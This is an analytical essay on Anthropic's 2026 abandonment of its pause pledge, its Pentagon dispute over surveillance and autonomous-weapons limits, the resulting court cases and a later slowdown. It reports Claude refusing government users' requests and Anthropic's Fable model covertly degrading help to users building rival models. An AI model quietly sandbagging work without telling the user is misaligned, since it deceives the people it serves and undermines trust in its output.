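The AI Safety Newsletter, published by the Center for AI Safety, described the change as part of a pattern in which companies weaken their commitments as their potential profits grow. It added that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had no robust commitment against releasing highly dangerous models. The lack of such commitments makes Anthropic's fear of careless rivals more plausible, and Anthropic's decision gave those rivals another reason not to make them.

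### Honesty and the choice of harms

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but became more positive after studying it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they thought the company had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it on paper and then use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. The second option would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred dropping the promise because they thought it was better to be honest than to keep a commitment the company would not follow.

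This is a good argument for removing a false promise, but Anthropic could have replaced it with firmer ones. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing or spending for the Roadmap's goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a certain capability. A company can keep such promises whatever its rivals do. Williams and Freund also think that if Anthropic believes only collective action will work, it should campaign harder for regulation.

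Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, raised a different objection. She told a reporter that since its first version, Anthropic's policy had focused on possible future catastrophes instead of the harm existing AI can do, such as ordinary chatbot errors. According to the article, which the AI Now Institute excerpted, people had used Claude in fraud schemes and to steal Mexican government data. If Khlaaf is right, keeping the promise to pause would have done little for the people AI was already harming.

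Anthropic answers that the RSP covers only catastrophic risks and that its usage policy and other research deal with the rest. This division is reasonable, but a pledge to stop development is a stronger commitment than a usage policy, and Anthropic made that pledge only about catastrophes. Khlaaf also said that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" to show that it was open for business. That motive is harder to accept, because in the same week Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon, a major customer, over limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude.

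### What people misjudged in 2023

Anthropic and its supporters foresaw that competition might make the promise hard to keep, which is why the policy had an escape clause. But they mistakenly expected tests to show clearly when a model had become dangerous, and they hoped this evidence would move governments to act. Anthropic now says that the tests were much more ambiguous than it expected and that government action has been slow. Karnofsky wrote that political support for slowing AI to make it safe had fallen well short of his hopes.

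By its own account, Anthropic was too optimistic mainly about governments and the science of testing. It says much less about whether its commercial interests made the promise harder to keep, and a company explaining why it broke with a policy has good reason to emphasise causes outside its control.

The charge of naivety better fits some of the advocates who trusted Anthropic. If the critic's account is accurate, they relied on what employees told them about a document that the company could rewrite. One commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise. But other advocates had argued since 2023 that governments should limit AI development directly, without waiting for companies' tests to show danger. One participant who had disagreed with them conceded that their view of these policies had "aged better than mine". Karnofsky still thought their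 hopes for an immediate pause had fared even worse, since he had seen almost no political support for one, but he agreed that "we can't leave this up to the companies".

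## The Pentagon dispute and the government's own limits, 2026

On 24 February 2026, a version of Anthropic's policy that no longer included the pledge to pause took effect. The same day, Amodei met Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, about Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude. The company's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop both restrictions.

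### The demand for any lawful use

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always contained the two exclusions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret clearance while those exclusions were in force.

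In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". In January Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions, each for a different reason. Amodei said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, an objection that a better model might remove. On surveillance, he argued that a promise to obey the law was not enough, because existing law was not written to address what AI made possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

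At the February meeting, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it refused. This designation means that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier from certain federal work. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security.

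Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month transition for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

### What OpenAI agreed to

That night OpenAI announced a deal to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman soon conceded that the company had rushed it, and on 2 March he announced stronger terms. The agreement lets the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes, the permission Anthropic had refused to give without exceptions. The terms that OpenAI made public qualify this in several ways:

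- The Pentagon may not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. The March amendment extends this to tracking people with personal data bought from companies.
- The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.
- Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) cannot use the models without a further change to the contract, by Altman's account.
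- The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI keeps control of its own safety filters.

The surveillance term seems to go beyond what the law already required, at least on purchased data. But it applies only to intentional surveillance, so it may not cover information about Americans that the military collects while looking for something else. The weapons term adds less, since it applies only where the government's own rules already require human control. OpenAI said the Pentagon would have to follow the rules as they stood at signing even if it later loosened them. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the company published only excerpts of the contract.

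### Two laws and two lawsuits

On 4 March Anthropic received two formal letters from Hegseth, each designating it a supply chain risk under a different law. The Pentagon had used the first law, section 3252, against threats to its most sensitive systems. Chambers (2026) explains that Congress passed the original version of that law because it feared counterfeit parts and malicious code in a global technology industry. The second, section 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

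| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | The heads of federal agencies |
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
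| Result by December 2026 | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

Anthropic had to sue twice because the 2018 law sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit and bars other courts from hearing them. It filed both cases on 9 March.

The San Francisco case moved first, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the section 3252 designation, Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors while the case continued. Within hours Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, posted that the other designation was still "in full force and effect". Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* reported that lawyers disagreed about whether he was right.

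On 8 April three D.C. Circuit judges declined to suspend the section 4713 designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. They decided that the harm of judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict outweighed the financial harm to one company, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026).

### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

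In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The government's only written justification was a four-page memo by Michael that came after Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement. Michael's main argument was that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door once the military was using it. By August the government had backed away from this argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

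The remaining claim was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them. She also held that they should have given the company a chance to respond first, and that it did not meet section 3252's definition of a risk.

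She thought the government's conduct showed that it did not really fear sabotage. Only days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security. Afterwards the Pentagon kept negotiating with the company and wrote that "we are very close here". Even in August, officials were discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model. This is good evidence against a fear of sabotage, because nobody who expected a supplier to sabotage its software would ask for more of it. It is weaker evidence against the narrower worry that Claude might refuse a task at a critical moment, since a customer can want a product and still doubt its reliability.

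Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and did not order it to accept Anthropic's exclusions. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic

Four weeks later, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, upheld the other designation. Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

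Anthropic argued that the 2018 law was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors. The majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something, for good reasons or bad. On this reading, a company that trains its model to refuse some tasks manipulates it to deny its use. The judges did not question Anthropic's intentions, but wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

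They also relied on an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Michael wrote that these questions raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever.

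That answer is the strongest part of the majority's case, because Lin's findings about back doors concern models the military already has. The evidence of past refusals is weaker. In one incident in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using Anthropic's commercial model, not the government version, and the company worked promptly to fix the problem.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She noted that "manipulate" appears in the law beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it too refers to subversion by deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a trade group that supported Anthropic in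 court, similarly argues that the ruling could make an open licence restriction look like a security threat.

Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI's agreement lets it keep its own safety filters. If the majority is right, the law could cover any of these developers. The agency head must still find that excluding a supplier is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the majority deferred heavily to Hegseth on both points. It accepted that he could make "a clean break" without examining every possible use of Claude.

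The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the two courts disagreed about motive. Lin found retaliation for public criticism, while the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. The refusal is a good explanation for why the Pentagon dropped Claude, but not for why Hegseth told contractors to cut every commercial tie with the company. Lin was reviewing that order, but the D.C. Circuit was not.

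On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would rehear the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

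### Buying data about Americans

A promise of lawful use protects people only as far as the law does. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. But apps also collect location data, and brokers sell it. During the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, no federal law generally stopped the military from buying such data about Americans without a warrant.

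Intelligence agencies had already bought data about Americans. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought phone location data and did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for it. The agency said its staff needed special permission to search the American data and had searched it five times in two and a half years. The NSA later acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet activity, though not the content of their messages. The Pentagon's manual for its intelligence agencies counts information that anyone can buy as publicly available.

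Amodei worried that AI could remove a practical limit on this kind of surveillance. An agency can buy records on millions of people, but it used to need analysts to link them and work out what they showed. A model could do that for everyone in the data, and each purchase might still be legal. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to require a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

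Enforcement falls mostly to the agencies' own lawyers, their inspectors general and the intelligence committees in Congress. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025. That month he also removed three members of the independent board that reviews counterterrorism surveillance, leaving too few to take official action. People can sue, but few learn that an agency has bought their data. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to have monitored them.

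### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it last rewrote in January 2023. The directive does not ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has said this does not require a person to approve each attack. Weapons must also go through rigorous testing in realistic conditions.

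Senior officials must review most fully autonomous weapons that could kill people, once before development and again before use. While negotiating with Anthropic, Michael was under secretary for research and engineering, one of the three officials responsible for the first review. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles while a human supervises.

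Anthropic's second exclusion went beyond existing rules, under which a fully autonomous weapon that passed the reviews would be a lawful use. The directive addresses Amodei's concern about reliability but leaves the judgement to the Pentagon. A company that trains a model may know more about how it fails, while the military knows more about the conditions in which it would use a weapon.

The directive is also a form of self-regulation. The Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days of changing it, but Congress does not have to approve the change. The international laws of war apply whatever the directive says. They require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians but do not specifically require a human to approve each attack.

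### What the Snowden disclosures showed

The surveillance programme that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed in June 2013 is the best-known case of the government secretly stretching a law. He leaked a court order under which the NSA was collecting records of millions of Americans' phone calls. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said.

The government relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it obtain records "relevant" to an authorised terrorism investigation. Its lawyers argued that nearly all call records were relevant, because investigators needed the whole collection to find the few connected to terrorists. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and at the time heard only the government's side, accepted this argument in 2006 and approved the programme repeatedly. Wyden and another senator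 warned in 2011 that the government had a secret interpretation of the law, but secrecy rules stopped them from describing it.

The government could fairly say that judges had approved the programme and that members of Congress had been able to learn about it. But in 2015 a federal appeals court in New York, an ordinary court that heard lawyers on both sides, held that the Patriot Act had never authorised it. Congress voted a month later to end the programme. Both acted only after a leak, and nine years after the secret court first approved the programme.

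This history matters for a contract that allows any lawful use, because the agency using the model is usually the first to decide what is lawful, and may do so in secret. OpenAI's ban on surveillance with purchased data reduces the problem by naming a specific practice, but the Pentagon would still be the first to judge whether it was tracking someone intentionally, and OpenAI might not see enough classified work to object.

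### The case for elected officials and courts

The government argues that a private company should not fill these gaps. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (quoted in CGTN, 2026). Voters can replace a president, and Congress can cut a programme's funding, but the public has no vote on Anthropic's leadership or its terms of use. Amodei accepted part of this argument when he wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

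There is also the practical argument that a military using several AI suppliers might have to follow several sets of rules, each of which a company could reinterpret in the middle of an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin had given too little weight to this uncertainty. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, and filed a brief for the government in Washington, but he agreed with Lin that the words "national security" should not end judicial review.

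The courts' handling of this dispute gives the government's argument some support. Lin blocked most of the measures within a month of Trump's order, and she later made officials defend their reasons against a written record. But Anthropic knew what the government had done to it and could afford to sue in two courts. People under secret surveillance usually have neither advantage. The D.C. Circuit majority also wrote that balancing the competing risks of military AI is up to the president and the Secretary of War, which leaves less for judges to check.

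Congress could do more than the courts or a supplier. A law against buying Americans' location data without a warrant would apply whichever model an agency used. Anthropic's exclusion covers only Claude, so it stopped having any effect wherever the Pentagon switched to another model. The government's argument is therefore strongest if Congress updates the law, but the Senate let the 2024 bill expire without a vote.

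## Whether defying the Pentagon was naive

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, Amodei knew the possible consequences. In his public statement, he listed Hegseth's threats and wrote that they did not change Anthropic's position. Critics still called the decision naive, most influentially the technology analyst Ben Thompson in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, published a few days later.

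### Thompson's argument from power

Thompson began with that weekend's American attack on Iran. He called international law "fake" because nobody can enforce it against a powerful state, and then applied the same reasoning to a company. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Laws and rights depend on somebody with the force to uphold them.
2. AI may become as powerful as nuclear weapons, or more so. Amodei encouraged the comparison in January, when he said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".
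3. No state will tolerate a private organisation that holds power on that scale and claims independence from the state.
4. By keeping the final say over how the military uses Claude, Anthropic claims that independence.
5. Anthropic must therefore accept a subservient position, or the government will destroy it or remove Amodei.

Thompson meant that AI models might rival the US military if progress continued as Amodei predicts, not that they already could. He thought the government had reason to act before that happened. He also called the designation an extreme measure, thought Hegseth's ban on contractors went beyond the law, and wrote that he did not want Anthropic destroyed.

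Readers disagreed about whether Thompson was predicting the government's behaviour or endorsing it. The blogger John Gruber (2026) read the essay as a case against rule by corporations, while the journalist Nilay Patel called it a "full-throated case for fascism". In *Ben Thompson* (2026), an interview on The a16z Show, Thompson said that it was "not a normative article" and that he regretted omitting that caveat. He was partly responsible for the confusion, because he had also written that "might still makes right" and told Anthropic to align itself with that reality. The essay makes most sense as practical advice that a company expecting to build something this powerful should expect governments to use force over it, and plan for that.

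Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who has spent years calling for government oversight of AI, recorded a reply on 25 March. He accepted that Thompson might be right about how powerful people behave, but objected that Thompson had slipped from describing their behaviour to accepting it. A harmful or unlawful act does not become acceptable because it was predictable. This is a good answer to anyone who used Thompson's essay to defend Hegseth, but it does not refute the essay's practical advice, since Anthropic could have been in the right and still have been unwise. Whether it was unwise depends on whether Thompson's forecast was sound.

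### Where the forecast is weak

Thompson's comparison between international and domestic law overlooks the fact that American officials usually obey American judges, even though the officials command the army, whereas nobody can make the United States obey an international court. MeriTalk reported that after Judge Lin's injunction in March, Anthropic could keep working with other federal agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work. The Pentagon had also softened its position before any judge ruled. In *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, Mowshowitz wrote that Hegseth's announcement would have been "corporate murder" if carried out as written, but that the formal notice was narrow enough not to be very disruptive.

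Thompson could answer that officials obey judges only while they choose to. In the interview he predicted that powerful AI would reopen questions about rights that people had thought settled for centuries. He may be right about some future crisis, but his prediction was little help to Anthropic in a contract dispute in 2026.

He is much stronger on the consequences of comparing AI to nuclear weapons. Amodei was talking about chip exports, and nothing he said about them committed him to state control of AI companies. But he wanted officials to take the comparison seriously, and he couldn't choose which conclusions they drew from it. After making that comparison in January, Amodei would struggle to argue in February that AI is an ordinary product whose seller sets the terms.

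Thompson himself explained in the interview why a state can't handle AI the way it handled the bomb. The US government built its own nuclear weapons, and it can track the material others would need to make them. AI models are software, and they cost so much to develop that companies must sell them to everyone. Thompson compared this with the early years of Intel, whose co-founder Bob Noyce sold chips to the government but would not design them for it, because the much larger commercial market would pay for faster progress. If Thompson is right about the economics, a government that destroyed a leading AI company would lose technology it could not easily afford to replace on its own.

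Anthropic also has no means of resisting force. Thompson gave the example of North Korea, which the United States cannot safely bomb because it has nuclear weapons. A commenter on the blog Noahpinion pointed out that if Amodei tried to become a dictator, the military could cut the power lines to his data centres.

The least convincing step in Thompson's argument is the claim that Anthropic was asserting independence from the state. He described its position as an "insistence on controlling the U.S. military". But Anthropic had refused two uses of its product and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which is hard to reconcile with seeking control over the military. Earlier in the essay, Thompson wrote that one could argue the stand-off was ending as it should, with the Pentagon replacing Claude. In that outcome Anthropic does not submit and the government does not destroy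 it, so those were never the only two options.

### Whether the government shared Thompson's reasoning

Wiblin also replied that the government's conduct did not fit the motive Thompson attributed to it. If officials had concluded that companies were building something like private nuclear weapons, he would have expected them to look at the whole industry, worry about careless developers and about China stealing the designs, ask Congress for new laws, and try to keep AI researchers on their side. Instead they punished one company for rejecting contract terms. OpenAI's willingness to sign a looser contract did nothing to reduce the power the company might one day hold.

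Dean Ball's *Clawed*, published in Hyperdimensional, provides further evidence. Ball, who according to the Hoover Institution was the main staff author of the administration's AI Action Plan, wrote that the administration regarded AI as a normal technology whose progress had begun to level off in the summer of 2025. Officials who believed that had no reason to fear a company as a rival to the military. Ball also noted that they had not designated DeepSeek, a Chinese developer he described as linked to the Chinese military.

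The military reportedly used Claude in the strikes on Iran a day after Hegseth announced the designation (WBUR, 2026). This is evidence against the idea that officials saw Anthropic as a dangerous independent power. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because a military entering a war may have to keep using a supplier it distrusts until it can install a replacement.

The motives that the two courts found, retaliation for criticism and the refusal of a contract term, also don't require Thompson's explanation. Officials could have had either motive in a dispute with a truck maker.

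Thompson has better evidence from June. The government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for every customer. It understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, though it thought the flaws this exposed were minor. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson wrote that the clash did not surprise him, and that a later model would be powerful enough to justify such drastic action if this one was not.

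This time the government did act because of what a model could do. That supports Thompson's view that states will step in as AI grows more powerful. It does not show that states must break the company, since Anthropic obeyed and the restriction was temporary. In a summary listed in Stratechery's *Government Organizations*, Thompson later judged that the administration was "very likely wrong about Fable".

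In the same June essay, Thompson argued that Anthropic had confirmed its critics' worst fears about it as a supplier by launching Fable with hidden safeguards that made it less effective at helping people build rival frontier models. Anthropic disclosed the policy in the model's documentation and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but users would not know when it was happening. After criticism, the company switched to openly handing such requests to a weaker model.

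He had a point, because Anthropic's best defence against the charge of sabotage was that it had stated its restrictions openly in a contract, and under the Fable policy it had planned to degrade its product without telling the user at the time. The policy makes the D.C. Circuit majority's worry about manipulation easier to understand, but it cannot have been a reason for the designation, which came three months earlier.

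### Andreessen's charge of hypocrisy

Marc Andreessen criticized the advocates who sided with Anthropic, writing on Twitter that every person who had been "in favor of government control of AI" was now against it. Wiblin, who had argued for such oversight, took this as a charge of hypocrisy. He replied that someone can support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for public safety and still object when the chief closes streets at random and demands bribes from drivers. Likewise, someone can support public oversight of how companies train frontier models without supporting every use of state power over those companies.

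Wiblin admitted that a preferred process can produce a bad result. Someone may think cities should decide what gets built, for example, even though the current mayor blocks all new housing. It is not hypocritical to weigh the process against the result in such a case, and people who favour AI regulation have always argued about its details.

This answers Andreessen's charge, but anyone designing new government powers still faces a related problem. The supporters of the fire chief's law could not know who the next chief would be. An advocate who asks for broad powers over AI companies and imagines only careful officials using them may well be naive, though not a hypocrite. Wiblin made a similar point about the Pentagon when he suggested that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome contractual limits because they would also restrain a less scrupulous successor.

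### Who elected Amodei

Palmer Luckey, founder of the military contractor Anduril, made a different argument that does not depend on AI being especially powerful. He asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. He argued that simple-sounding limits hide policy decisions. A company that allows autonomous systems only for defence must decide what "autonomous" and "defence" mean, including whether an aircraft carrier parked off a hostile country's coast counts as defence. Luckey concluded that the United States could not leave such decisions to companies, even if it agreed with them.

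Thompson kept this argument separate from his own, but he agreed with it. If the law is not the standard for what the military may do with AI, he wrote, then someone else has to set it, and nobody elected Amodei. He shared Amodei's fears about surveillance. He had long worried that privacy laws assumed surveillance took effort, such as physically tapping a phone line, that computers had made unnecessary. He wanted Congress to deal with this. When people told him Congress would never act, he replied in the interview that they were giving up on the democratic process in favour of "unelected, unaccountable individuals".

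Wiblin replied that refusing to sell is not governing, since the Pentagon could still use another company's model for whatever Anthropic declined to support. He thought that forcing people to work on projects they oppose, under threat of ruin, was much less democratic than letting them decline. He also said that Anthropic's contract prevented it from suddenly cutting the military off, and that the Pentagon accepted the same termination conditions from OpenAI.

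Scott Alexander had made a similar case before the designation, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*. He thought it reasonable for a military to want no contract clauses restricting it, but in that case it should not sign them. Since the Pentagon had signed, it could cancel the contract, pay any damages and go to OpenAI or Google. AI's strategic importance might have changed this if Anthropic had been the only supplier. Alexander also denied that citizens owe the military more than the law requires. If a law did compel Anthropic to help, he wrote, the company should either obey or disobey openly and accept the punishment. He thought the Defense Production Act would have been less bad than the designation, because using it would have made the government look authoritarian.

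Neither reply fully answers Luckey, because a supplier's refusal can affect policy once a customer depends on that supplier. Ball took this problem more seriously. He wrote that the administration "has a point" and distinguished technical limits from policy limits. A manufacturer may say that a fighter jet is not certified to fly above a certain altitude, but it would be stranger for it to forbid the air force to fly the jet that high. Ball thought that companies probably should not set policy limits, and that the military should not accept them.

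Two administrations had accepted Anthropic's terms, and Ball argued that this alone showed they did not grossly violate the norms of defence contracting. He called the agreement "not illegal, just perhaps unwise". If the Pentagon had changed its mind, it could have cancelled the contract and told its contractors not to accept similar terms from their own suppliers. Punishing the company instead, he argued, threatened private property. By the same logic, the Pentagon could demand everyone's Google searches and designate Google a risk if it refused.

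Ball's distinction makes Anthropic's exclusion of autonomous weapons look easier to defend than its exclusion of surveillance. The objection to weapons was mostly that Claude was not reliable enough, which resembles an ordinary technical limit. The objection to surveillance was a judgement about values, which a company has less right to make on Luckey's reasoning. Thompson nevertheless found the surveillance exclusion far more persuasive, because he thought the country had to trust its military to judge its own weapons. So people who agree that elected officials should decide can still disagree about which of Anthropic's limits went too far.

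Both sides also appealed to public opinion. Thompson guessed that OpenAI, which had made a deal, was closer to the public's view than Anthropic. But Wiblin cited a YouGov/Economist poll in which nearly twice as many Americans supported letting AI companies restrict military use of their tools as said the military should be able to use them however it wants. The poll is good evidence against Thompson's guess but weaker evidence about democracy, because people who like a restriction may still want Congress to write it.

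Alexander gave the best reason for putting limits in a contract as well as in law, which is that the government then has to go to court instead of the company. If the Pentagon asked for something illegal under an agreement that allowed all lawful uses, secrecy rules would probably stop Anthropic from mentioning it, let alone suing. If the contract specifically excluded that use, Anthropic could refuse, and the Pentagon would have to find a way to sue over classified work. The exclusion helps only if the company finds out what the military is doing with its model.

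### How the forecasts turned out

Neither of the two options Thompson gave in March had come about by December 2026. Anthropic still had its exclusions, and Amodei still ran the company. Anthropic's revenue had grown about ninefold in the ten months to August. Thompson wrote during the year that its business with other companies was "reaching escape velocity". He concluded that a compromise with the government, which was not one of his two options, had become more important.

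The growth doesn't show that defiance was good for business. Demand for Anthropic's models was rising quickly anyway, and the March injunction protected the company from the broadest measures. Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* noted that the injunction had eased fears of Anthropic becoming "an industry pariah". Growth might have been slower without that ruling.

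Wiblin did better in the short run. He thought Anthropic would probably win a preliminary injunction, and it won one the day after he recorded his reply. He also expected a victory to set a precedent that would help protect the whole industry from economic coercion. But Lin's ruling does not bind other judges, while the D.C. Circuit's decision binds later panels of the court that hears challenges under the 2018 law. Unless the full court reverses that decision, AI companies are in a weaker legal position than when the law was untested. Anthropic could hardly have avoided this risk by staying out of court, because the designation would then have stood unopposed.

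Anthropic's supporters were too gloomy about its immediate prospects. Alexander warned that the designation could be fatal to the company and that the government could impose it without legal review, but two courts reviewed it. His footnote saying that it might cover only military contracts was much closer to the truth. Ball predicted that customers and foreign governments would see American AI as riskier and that investors would charge more to fund it. Anthropic's revenue gives little sign that customers were frightened, but in June customers lost access to two models overnight because of a government order, which is the kind of risk Ball had in mind.

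### What Anthropic could have known in February

The rulings and the revenue came later, so they can't settle whether the decision was naive when Anthropic made it. The company had little to lose from the contract itself, which was worth at most about $100 million a year, less than 2% of its revenue at the October 2025 rate. It had far more to lose if the government targeted its other business. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply Claude's computing power, and all three hold Pentagon contracts. A ban on contractors having any dealings with Anthropic could have shut the company down if it had held.

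Hegseth had threatened Anthropic with a designation that nobody had used against an American company before. Anthropic could reasonably expect a court to strike down the most extreme version, since Thompson and Ball both saw within days that Hegseth's order went beyond his powers. But the company could not know whether a judge would act before customers left. Defying the Pentagon was a serious gamble, but Amodei's statement shows that he had at least considered the main threats.

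The exclusions covered only Claude, so it would have been naive to think that refusing the Pentagon would keep AI out of mass surveillance. The refusal makes sense as a decision not to take part, and as a way to make a hidden question public.

The timing was also more sensible than Thompson's argument suggests. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel called the dispute a "warning shot". He thought the military probably did not yet depend on these models for critical work, but that within 20 years AI would make up 99% of the workforce in the military, the government and private business. If governments become less tolerant as AI becomes more powerful, as Thompson believes, a company that wants to contest the terms should do so early, while the government can still do without the company's models.

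Anthropic more likely misjudged the effect of its own warnings. It had told governments for years that AI could be as dangerous as any weapon, and seems to have expected them to respond with careful regulation. Thompson was right that such warnings could also lead governments to demand control. Hegseth's particular threats were much easier to foresee in the last week of February than a future administration's use of those warnings had been years earlier.

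Advocates who watched the dispute faced a different temptation, which was to trust Anthropic more on other issues too. Alexander wrote that Amodei's willingness to stand up to the Pentagon made him more confident in Amodei's other decisions. A reader who replied to Wiblin was more wary. This reader wrote that nobody they knew in the effective altruism movement, which has close ties to AI safety, had taken the government's side, but that many had become "increasingly uncritical supporters of Anthropic" because the government was so obviously in the wrong. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic would risk a great deal over surveillance, but much weaker evidence of how it would behave under pressure from competitors. In the same week that it defied Hegseth, Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause because, it said, its rivals would not stop.

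## Slower development by choice, September to December 2026

Nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Two months earlier, OpenAI had shelved a model it planned to release in October. When Anthropic raised the idea of a slowdown earlier that year, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of one and that Amodei wanted to carry on at full speed.

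### Why Amodei changed his mind

Campaigners have proposed pausing AI since 2023. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that a pause made little sense then because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Slowing down to study their alignment risks felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure if a slowdown gave them even an extra year or two before models became critically capable.

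This explains why alignment researchers would gain more from a delay now. But Amodei also wants the time for public debate about how society should use AI, and the public would have benefited from extra time for that in 2023 too.

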